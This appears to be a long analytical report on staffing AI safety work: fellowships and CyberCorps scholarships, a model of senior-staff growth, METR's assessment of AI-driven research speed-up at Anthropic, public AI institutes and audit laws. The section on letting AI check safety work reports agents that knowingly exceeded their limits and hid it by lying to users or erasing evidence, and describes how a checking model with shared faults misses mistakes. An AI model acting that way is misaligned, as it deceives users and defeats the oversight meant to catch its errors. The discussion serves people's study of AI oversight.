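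Doctoral programmes take longer, but they can ground students in two fields that people otherwise learn separately, which matters more for linking roles than for production engineering. A doctorate of about four years saves no time compared with four years in a job. In Britain, King's College London and Imperial College London have run a joint doctoral centre for safe and trusted AI since 2019, and the University of York's centre for the safety of autonomous systems took its first students in 2024. These are the nearest thing to the graduate courses combining machine learning with safety engineering that the US National Academies want. Most of York's first students will finish in 2028 or later. The London centre's earliest graduates are already at work, so it should be possible to compare them with people who learned on the job, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

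### Scholarships in return for public service

Governments can also pay for a degree and require some years of work in return. On 28 July 2026, NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities, under CyberAICorps, which expands the American computer security scholarship scheme CyberCorps to include AI. MeriTalk reports that scholars must afterwards work in AI or cybersecurity for a government organisation for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They will learn to use AI to detect and investigate attacks, and to build AI systems that withstand attacks. Besides lectures, they will have internships, security laboratories and projects based on problems that governments face.

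Details of two of the grants allow a rough estimate of the cost:

| University | Grant | Scholars | Grant per scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Technological University | $1.9 million | 11 | about $173,000 |
| University of West Florida | $1.74 million | 16 | about $109,000 |

*Michigan Technological University receives $1.9 million NSF award to support cybersecurity* (Fournier, 2026) describes the Michigan awards as two-year full scholarships, so the grant comes to about $86,000 per scholar per year. The West Florida grant also pays for stipends and professional development, according to Business News This Week, and such grants usually cover some of the university's administration. Scholars therefore receive less than either figure, and the figures may differ because of fees, the length of the scholarships or the mix of degrees. The Defense Department budgets over $100,000 a year for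 each scholar in a similar scheme (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *5.14.25 Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy*, 2025), so the Michigan figure isn't unusual.

*Saving CyberCorps* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, estimates that CyberCorps brings in talent at nearly half the cost of recruiting from the private sector. The article compares promising graduates with people who already have experience, and presents not having to pay for experience as an advantage for the government. An organisation that needs experience doesn't save much this way, because somebody still has to train the graduates.

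The scheme is also small. If the other twelve universities support 11 to 16 scholars each, the first awards will produce about 150 to 220 graduates. In 2025 the Defense Department alone said it was short of more than 20,000 cybersecurity professionals, according to IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance*. The department has since started a cheaper route, a 12-month apprenticeship that requires no conventional degree, but it pays only $22,584 a year. Few experienced engineers or people with a mortgage could accept that, though apprentices may take a second job outside working hours.

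### CyberCorps after the hiring freeze

CyberCorps has been running since 2001, so it has a long record of participants' outcomes, which the AI safety fellowships lack. Until 2025 the record looked good. Among those who found jobs between 2015 and October 2025, 55% did so within three months of graduating and 81% within six. In NSF's evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated the graduates above other employees in similar posts, but universities choose scholars competitively, so part of the difference probably existed before the training. About 14% of recent graduates said their employer had sent them on remedial training in basic skills that the programme should have taught them.

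About half of the graduates who had finished their service one to eight years earlier had left their first post within three years. This is weak evidence about whether they stayed in government, because NSF counts a promotion to a different job with the same employer as leaving.

The government then froze hiring, and from February 2025 NASA, the health department and other agencies cancelled job offers to scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Scholars have 18 months after graduation to find a qualifying job, and jobs with government contractors don't count. If they don't find one, the scholarship turns into a loan. One student expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 of earlier debt. Officials told the scholars to "get creative" in their search, and cancelled the annual careers fair.

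NSF's own report gives a placement rate of 95.3% as of 1 October 2025, which seems to contradict this, but the rate leaves out 410 graduates whom NSF lists as still looking for work within their 18 months. Including them lowers it to 88%, and that is an average over more than twenty years, most of them good ones. The scheme has about 450 graduates a year, and at the usual pace about 200 of them would still be looking three months after graduating, roughly half the number listed. The year-by-year figures in the same table add up to only 210 people still looking, but those rows also omit about 600 of the graduates in the totals, so 410 is more likely to be right.

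The government tried to limit the damage. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal staffing, planned to postpone the deadlines for everyone affected, and in November 2025 it said that no scholars had yet had to start repaying, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. When internships were scarce in the summer of 2025, 27 universities gave 76 scholars paid research work instead. The scholars kept learning, but they did so at university, and the scholarship was meant to move them out of it.

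In 2026 CISA, the main civilian cyberdefence agency, offered about 100 internships and then withdrew them when its parent department ran out of funding. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026) quotes an official who apologised to applicants for doing this to them two years in a row. The agency was still hiring some graduates for critical posts. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports that an OPM official expected to place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. But in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026), the government told universities that CyberCorps's target of about 70% of scholars entering federal jobs wasn't achievable in the near term, and suspended it. OPM told CyberScoop that placement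 requirements hadn't changed, which presumably means scholars still owe their years of service.

Many graduates did not find federal jobs in the months after the freeze, and there seems to be no public count of how many have found one since. The longer-term harm may be to the scheme's reputation. In *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, several participants told CyberScoop that they regretted joining. One suggested that the government offer a scholarship only if there is a job for the scholar to fill. This would be a sensible rule for CyberAICorps, which ties its scholars to the same employer.

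### How fast a hundred senior people can train successors

Fellowships and scholarships produce juniors, who need somebody to guide them. A simple model shows how much this limits the field. Suppose it has 100 senior people, each of whom can supervise three juniors at a time. A junior takes four years to become senior, and half of them then leave for other work.

The 100 seniors take on 300 juniors. After four years, 150 of these stay on as seniors, so there are now 250, who can take on 750 juniors. The number of seniors multiplies by 2.5 every four years, which is a growth of 25.7% a year (2.5 to the power of ¼ is 1.257). In general:

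yearly growth = (1 + juniors per senior × share who stay)^(1 ÷ years to become senior) − 1

To compare ways of speeding this up, improve one number at a time by a third:

| Change | Yearly growth | Seniors after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.7% | 1,563 |
| Hire 33 extra seniors from industry at the start | 25.7% | 2,083 |
| Each senior supervises four juniors instead of three | 31.6% | 2,700 |
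| Two-thirds of juniors stay instead of half | 31.6% | 2,700 |
| Juniors become senior in three years instead of four | 35.7% | 3,906 |

In this model, faster training helps most whatever the starting numbers, because the new seniors start supervising sooner, and so do the people they train. Hiring extra seniors once doesn't change the growth rate, but it puts the field a third ahead in every later year.

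Some people who become senior after three years won't be as good as they would have been after four. But the share of juniors who stay and are good enough could fall from 50% to 33% before the faster programme lost its advantage. Giving each senior a fourth junior is riskier. If the extra junior leaves less time for the others, so that everyone takes five years to become senior instead of four, growth falls to 24.6%, slightly lower than with three juniors.

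The model's growth estimate is optimistic because it leaves out departures among seniors. If 10% leave every year, only 66 of the original 100 remain after four years. The total then reaches 216 instead of 250, and yearly growth drops to about 21%, even if the remaining seniors take over the juniors of those who left. Keeping experienced people therefore matters a good deal to a small evaluator.

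Nobody knows how many people in AI safety can supervise others. If there were 500, and the field grew at the rate in the first row, they could supervise about 500 new juniors a year. If 80% of the 2,000 or more people finishing research fellowships in 2026 looked for work in the field, at least 1,600 would compete for those places, and about two-thirds would not find a supervisor. Another fellowship for beginners would then increase competition without increasing the number of people who become senior.

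Placements for experienced engineers would produce more senior staff than placements for beginners. A beginner fills a supervised place for four years and has an even chance of staying, so each place produces one senior person every eight years on average. If an experienced engineer needs only one year to learn what is particular to AI safety, and is just as likely to stay, the same place produces one every two years.

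## Whether AI systems will do the scarce work

A four-year plan to train senior engineers assumes that the job will still exist in 2030, which some people doubt. METR reported that by June 2026 AI agents could complete software tasks that would take people weeks. If agents soon design and check whole systems as well, experienced engineers will stop being scarce, and money spent on training a workforce would do more good if spent on computing power to run the agents.

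The opposite view is that people with judgement become more valuable as code becomes easier to produce. An evaluation organisation that can build ten tests with the effort one used to take needs somebody who knows which ten to build and can tell when one is broken.

Much depends on how much of the job AI speeds up. Writing code is 25–35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026), who writes about the productivity of AI coding tools. Suppose that a safety test takes a team 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code, and that AI makes coding ten times faster but changes nothing else:

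| Task | One test without AI | One test with AI | Two tests with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Design and review | 35 hours | 35 hours | 70 hours |
| Work with domain experts | 35 hours | 35 hours | 70 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 73 hours | 146 hours |

An evaluator that still wants one test needs about a quarter less work. If the time saved leads it to run two tests, the total work rises by 46%, and nearly all of that total is design, review and dealing with experts. Even if coding took no time, each test would take 70 hours, so the team could run at most 43% more tests. People who expect AI to replace engineers would answer that agents will speed up the other tasks too. If agents made every task ten times faster, the existing staff could run ten tests in the time one takes now, and the shortage would end.

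### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far agents have gone beyond coding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 people and saw employee surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on training, computing power and staffing. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests.

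The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many AI tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

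Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by allowing for the one-off jump in ability that usually comes with a much bigger training run, like the one behind Mythos, one of the models tested. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish.

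Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the cuts leave outsiders almost no way to check the 80% figure, which is the most important one for deciding how much of the work still depends on people.

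METR was told that AI mostly helps researchers and does little on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. According to McCandlish's statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

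Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI, quotes a researcher interviewed by METR who said that only ideas and computing power now held them back, and no longer code. Another said that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. If these remarks are typical, Anthropic would gain much more from adding an engineer who thinks of better experiments than from adding one who mainly writes code.

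### How much faster the researchers work

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If coding is nearly a third of the job, faster coding alone can't explain a twelvefold gain. Either AI has also cut most of the time people spend on planning, reading and analysing results, or they overestimate the gain. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier Anthropic survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

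A gain of that size is possible, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, so Cotra treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important:

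speed of finding methods = √labour × √computing power for experiments

Making research two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Good methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates today's gain at roughly tenfold but stresses how uncertain this is.

The weak point is the assumption about computing power. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that isn't the same as computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when researchers get faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing power. His model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Doubling software progress then takes 3.5 times as much labour (2 to the power of 1/0.55) if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing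 power also doubles. When computing power rises in step with labour, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. The share would be higher if additional computing power got rapidly more expensive, because Anthropic would then have bought less of it.

Forecasts in this area have held up poorly. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very unlikely to be already as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but still considers it plausible that a lack of computing power will slow progress later.

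A small evaluator shouldn't expect the same gain as Anthropic. It lacks Anthropic's unreleased models and the computing power to test ten ideas at once, so its staff still have to choose carefully which one to try.

### Trials with developers

Controlled trials don't rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, but the tools change faster than researchers can run the trials. METR's best-known trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, used tools from the first half of 2025 and is now out of date. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased the time by 19%.

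METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). These were probably the people AI helped most, so the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up overall and 25% for the developer who gained most. Becker and colleagues thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but called their data very weak evidence of how much.

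METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave every participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares one model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the study was a pilot with a single task, which had an obvious measure of success.

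None of METR's trials separates juniors from seniors. The economists Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and their colleagues did so in a study of nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom received an early AI tool that completes lines of code. Those with the tool finished 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. But by late 2025, employers were telling MATS that seniors gained far more. Both may be right, because completing a line mainly helps people who don't know how to write it, whereas people need to be able to judge a whole feature to benefit from an agent that writes one. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether seniors gain more from current agents.

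### The work, task by task

AI has taken over writing code more completely than any other task. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its programs. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The ability to write code is therefore the wrong main reason for an evaluator to hire someone in 2026.

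AI's record in design depends on whether there is a score to improve. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up a training program, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast less than a year later. Designing a safety test has no such score. For its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR had AI models design new evaluations. Its researchers judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This is the evidence on AI's abilities that comes closest to the work AI safety organisations can't find people to do. It covers public models, and the researchers may have preferred designs like their own, but the same models were making rapid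 progress on coding. A likely reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for months whether the idea was good.

Engineers at Anthropic now direct and check code instead of typing it, so reviewing takes up a large part of their day. A person who used to read 200 lines a day can't read 1,600 with the same care, so the company has to choose what people will review and leave the rest to AI, which can also review code and doesn't get tired.

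It is harder to judge how well AI draws out requirements. Models already help people write them down, and a model using the published studies of sepsis alarms might well prompt a doctor to specify whether the alarm has to come before treatment, something a newly hired analyst might forget to ask. But real work seldom begins with a clear question. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree at the end about whether the job was done well. Most AI tests leave this out, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would work with a nurse and a hospital manager who want different alarms.

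Models can help gather data from experts by drafting the instructions, labelling the routine cases and finding labels that look wrong. That leaves the cases on which experts disagree. METR's update has some evidence on work of this kind, because models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Medicine differs from philosophy, but a disputed scan, like a disputed argument, has no agreed answer to check against. Somebody also has to persuade busy radiologists to take part and a hospital to release its records.

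People don't automatically trust an AI system with work it is able to do. In the spring of 2026 Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, but *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that such a record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Trust also matters in safety research. In METR's investigation, an AI agent could probably have compared the growth rates, but Anthropic first had to decide who could see its secrets, and its employees then had to speak openly to those people. The advantage humans have in being trusted may not last, since people who work with agents every day may come to trust them more than a human outsider.

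Responsibility is the task that AI is least able to take over, more for legal reasons than technical ones. A model can't lose a medical licence, go to court or resign. Somebody also has to decide when the measurements are inconclusive. Anthropic promises stronger precautions above a certain threshold, roughly the point at which AI doubles the speed of the company's progress. In August the company said that the speed-up was below two. METR's calculation with Anthropic's private data gave 1.97, according to Rodriguez. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A more precise calculation can't settle such a question. Still, one person can sign for the work of a hundred agents, so responsibility will protect only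 a few senior jobs.

### Letting AI check safety work

If people can't read everything that agents write, other agents can check it. This is sensible for most software, but it is less reliable for work meant to make AI safe, because the checker may have the same faults as the system it checks.

Suppose that agents make 1,000 changes a week to a safety system, and that 20 of the changes contain a serious mistake. An AI reviewer that finds 90% of mistakes misses two. Now suppose that ten of the 20 come from a false assumption that the reviewer shares, for example that an incomplete log records every command. If the reviewer finds nine of the ordinary mistakes but only one of these, it misses ten. People who read a random 50 of the 990 approved changes have only a 40% chance of seeing any of those ten, and they may not notice the mistake when they do. Testing the reviewer on planted mistakes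 may not reveal the problem either, because people plant the kinds of mistake they already know about.

The faults may also be deliberate. METR's June report charts incidents in which agents knowingly exceeded their limits, and rates how far each agent went to hide it, for instance by lying to users or erasing evidence. If a model behaves like this, a second copy of it is a poor choice for checking its work. It helps to use an older or differently trained model, and to send people the cases on which two models disagree, but both methods still need someone who can tell which model is right.

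Correctness research is better placed where it can use mathematical proof. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an agent can write the proof without anyone having to trust the agent. But the proof shows only that the system meets the requirement as written. A proof about the sepsis alarm is of little use if the requirement leaves out the timing. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the requirement, and domain experts and the people who work with them are needed to get it right.

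### Where the next senior engineers would come from

Today's senior engineers learned to judge code by writing a lot of it, much of it bad, in junior jobs. If AI agents do the junior work, employers can save money by not hiring juniors, and in ten years there may be nobody experienced enough to check the agents' work.

Junior hiring had already weakened by 2025. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared American companies that had adopted generative AI with those that hadn't, and found that junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. AI may not be the whole cause, because interest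 rates rose sharply in the same period and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. These figures also predate the agents of 2026. In AI safety, few of the jobs that AIS Hiring Snapshot counted in June 2026 were open to beginners, but there is no earlier count to compare this with.

Hiring fewer juniors would have a slow but large effect on the supply of senior people. In the earlier model, a field that starts with 100 senior people has 1,563 after 12 years. If employers hire half as many juniors, it has 536. To make up the difference, juniors would have to become senior in less than two and a half years instead of four.

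AI could help engineers learn faster, since an agent can explain an unfamiliar program at any hour, but it could also stop them learning. In a randomised trial for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior engineers use a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, though the difference could have been due to chance. They then scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, against 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on finding errors in code, the skill needed to check agents' work. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it do the work.

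No single employer has much reason to solve this, because an engineer it spends four years training may leave for a company that trained nobody. Each would rather hire senior engineers whom others have paid to train. A frontier company can expect to keep some of its juniors, but a non-profit with ten staff can't count on keeping any.

The loss of junior posts matters more the longer agents take to learn to do the judging as well. If they learn within two years, somebody who starts as a junior today will never be needed as a senior, while an experienced engineer who takes one year to move into AI safety will have done a year of useful work. If it takes ten years, a field that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 will be short of seniors for most of that time. Hiring too few juniors is the worse mistake, because an unneeded junior costs a few years' salary and can do something else, but nobody can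 produce an engineer with eight years of practice at short notice. Employers who take on juniors could have them look for faults in an agent's code before seeing what a senior colleague or another agent found. This takes an hour or two a week and gives them practice in the part of the job that agents do worst.

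## Staffing public institutes and independent audits

Governments that want to check frontier AI models now need people who already have experience, because they can't wait for today's juniors to become senior. They can hire experienced people into a public AI institute, or pass a law that makes AI companies pay independent auditors, organisations outside both the company and the government, to check their models or safety practices.

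### How the UK AI Security Institute hires

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, with experience from companies, universities and non-profits. Its budget is about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October the British government promised it a further £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

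British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition, a rule enforced by the Civil Service Commission. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* describes the arrangement they reached. The law allows exceptions that the needs of the civil service justify, and the Commission approved a class of them in advance. This let the institute hire a small number of specialists without open competition, as long as the jobs and interviews stayed within agreed limits. The Commission monitored the results, raised the number of exceptions and later offered other organisations the same arrangement. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

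The Commission gives no figures for how long hiring now takes. The AI Security Institute's September 2026 job advert, *Control Red Team*, lists up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. Few applicants are likely to complete all six in a week, so the institute seems to have avoided the formal competition but still to hire as cautiously as other employers in the field.

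According to the same advert, the institute pays more than the civil service usually does by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. At the top level, a specialist receives a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base alone, or about £21,600. An older institute advert, reposted by the job site Jobijoba in April 2025, listed the same £145,000 total with a smaller base and a larger allowance. The top rate apparently hasn't changed in a year and a half, while METR raised its advertised salaries by more than a tenth in a few months.

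Paying 100 people the top rate with pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year before employer's taxes, or a quarter of the institute's budget. The institute also has to pay for computing and research grants. Even so, the salary ceiling seems to reflect a decision about what civil servants should earn more than a shortage of money.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. For other jobs, applicants need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. Some jobs also require security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' residence in Britain, or ten for the highest clearance. A foreign engineer can therefore join quickly but may wait years to do the most sensitive work. The stricter nationality rule for non-technical jobs may also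 make linking roles harder to fill, because people who explain technical results to officials often have titles such as policy adviser or programme manager.

In November 2026 the institute's careers page listed no technical vacancies. An employer short of applicants usually leaves its adverts up, so this is weak evidence that something else was limiting the institute's hiring at the time. But the page may have been empty because the institute recruits in rounds, since its September advert had a closing date.

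The institute's leadership has changed a great deal, though these pages don't give a turnover rate. In June it had an interim director, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. By November Irving had left. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November de Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its two directors.

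In July a new government added to the upheaval by deciding to break up the institute's department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the new department to need 12 months to settle, during which about three generations of frontier models would appear. The Prime Minister has since offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If many accept, the institute's work could easily grow faster than its staff.

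### Washington, Brussels and visas

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its $10 million would pay about 50 people at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in 2025, and leave nothing for computing. That salary is almost exactly the UK institute's maximum, and METR's lowest advertised salary for technical staff is nearly 50% higher.

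CAISI probably has worse problems than its hiring rules. Since the end of 2023, federal agencies have been able to hire AI specialists directly, without ranking the candidates first. They can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits for two years, and extend the loan to four. But most federal jobs are open only to American citizens, which excludes many machine-learning researchers who work in the United States.

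A shortage of testers can also hurt the companies. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a report that officials wanted the delay partly to finish building their system for testing models. A company that loses weeks of sales this way has a reason to want a better-staffed CAISI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill that month that would have given the centre $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

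The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff. That figure includes lawyers, policy specialists and assistants, so it isn't comparable with the UK's 100 technical staff. The office has recruited specialists on fixed-term contracts open only to EU citizens, which rules out most British and American candidates, and it has already lost some eligible candidates because it hires slowly. Britain has eased both nationality restrictions and hiring delays for technical jobs, which suggests that a regulator can do this without giving up oversight of who gets hired.

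Private evaluators and companies in the United States can hire foreigners, usually on an H-1B visa, but in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers abroad, initially for a year. The fee would add about a third to the first-year cost of employing someone on METR's lowest technical salary, and would double the cost for a university researcher paid $100,000. Large AI companies can afford the fee more easily than small non-profits, so it probably worsens the competition for people already in the country. It may also help the UK institute attract people, though nobody seems to have measured that.

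### Experts with ties to the companies

Public institutes and auditors that want people with experience of frontier models will find most of them among those who have worked for the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. These requirements often conflict. For example, an engineer who has spent five years at Anthropic knows where its systems might be weak but probably owns shares in the company.

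Sending this engineer to assess OpenAI doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone with Anthropic shares may profit if a competitor gets a bad report. An evaluator could require new staff to sell their shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and people who expect them to rise won't want to. The requirement could exclude more of the experienced candidates than low pay does. It is still worth having for whoever signs the report. A former employee with shares could train the team or help design its tests without deciding the report's conclusions.

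The UK institute takes some people on secondment, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period. This raises a similar difficulty, because an engineer on loan from an AI company will return to managers who may resent an unfavourable report. A doctor on loan from a hospital brings few such conflicts. The American loan scheme avoids the problem by excluding businesses, but this also excludes most of the people who have built frontier models.

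People also move in the other direction. Hashim lists economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser who joined AI companies in 2026. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. An auditor who hopes for such a job may hesitate to criticise a future employer. American law requires accountants who have audited a public company to wait a year before taking a senior finance job there. A similar rule for AI auditors would make audits more credible, but the work less attractive to people who already have better offers.

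The companies also influence the choice of people more directly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November let it, in many cases, approve each member of the team and choose which employees they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. A company has good reasons to keep a competitor's employee out of its offices, but if it can reject anyone, an evaluator has a reason to hire people the company is likely to accept.

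### What the audit laws would require

Publishing everything isn't a realistic way to check an AI company, because some of its safety information would help attackers or competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that other industries handle this by letting independent auditors see confidential information and publish their conclusions. Several American legislators want to make such audits compulsory. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes where four of their plans stood in mid-November:

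| Plan | What auditors would assess | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a company keeps its own safety promises | Passed |
| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Compliance every year, and catastrophic risks about every four months | The two chambers were negotiating a final text |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, as well as whether they follow them | Introduced, but unlikely to pass in this Congress |
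| Bill by Representatives Jacobs and Beyer | Not yet specified, though the government would do some of the work during a transition | No text published |

In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for auditing organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies with the most powerful AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

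Audit plans differ greatly in the people they require. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor can check that the company kept its promise by looking at the test records and their dates, and asking who approved the release. Judging whether the promise was good enough means deciding whether those tests would have detected a dangerous model. That takes a biologist, a machine-learning researcher, an engineer who can rerun the tests, and someone who can get the three to agree on what to measure.

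So the Illinois law should be much easier to staff than the Massachusetts bill. A recruiter's account of a similar job, The Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026), supports this. A technology company wanted consultants to check its uses of AI against its own policies. The recruiter found only a handful of people who already did exactly this, but privacy lawyers and risk specialists could adapt. The company trained them before they started, and later searches went much faster. The recruiter has an interest in presenting the search as a success, but checking whether a company follows a written policy is familiar work for many professions.

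### How many evaluators Massachusetts would need

Suppose the Massachusetts rules covered the six companies that signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them. Three evaluations a year at each would make 18. If an evaluator works 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, then

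evaluators needed = companies × evaluations a year × people per evaluation × weeks per evaluation ÷ 44

The size of one evaluation is the hardest part to estimate. Recent work inside the companies gives a rough range:

| Type of evaluation | People | Weeks | Evaluators needed for 18 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium review | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Full investigation of one kind of risk | 6 | 17 | 42 |
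| Full investigations of four kinds of risk | 24 | 17 | 167 |

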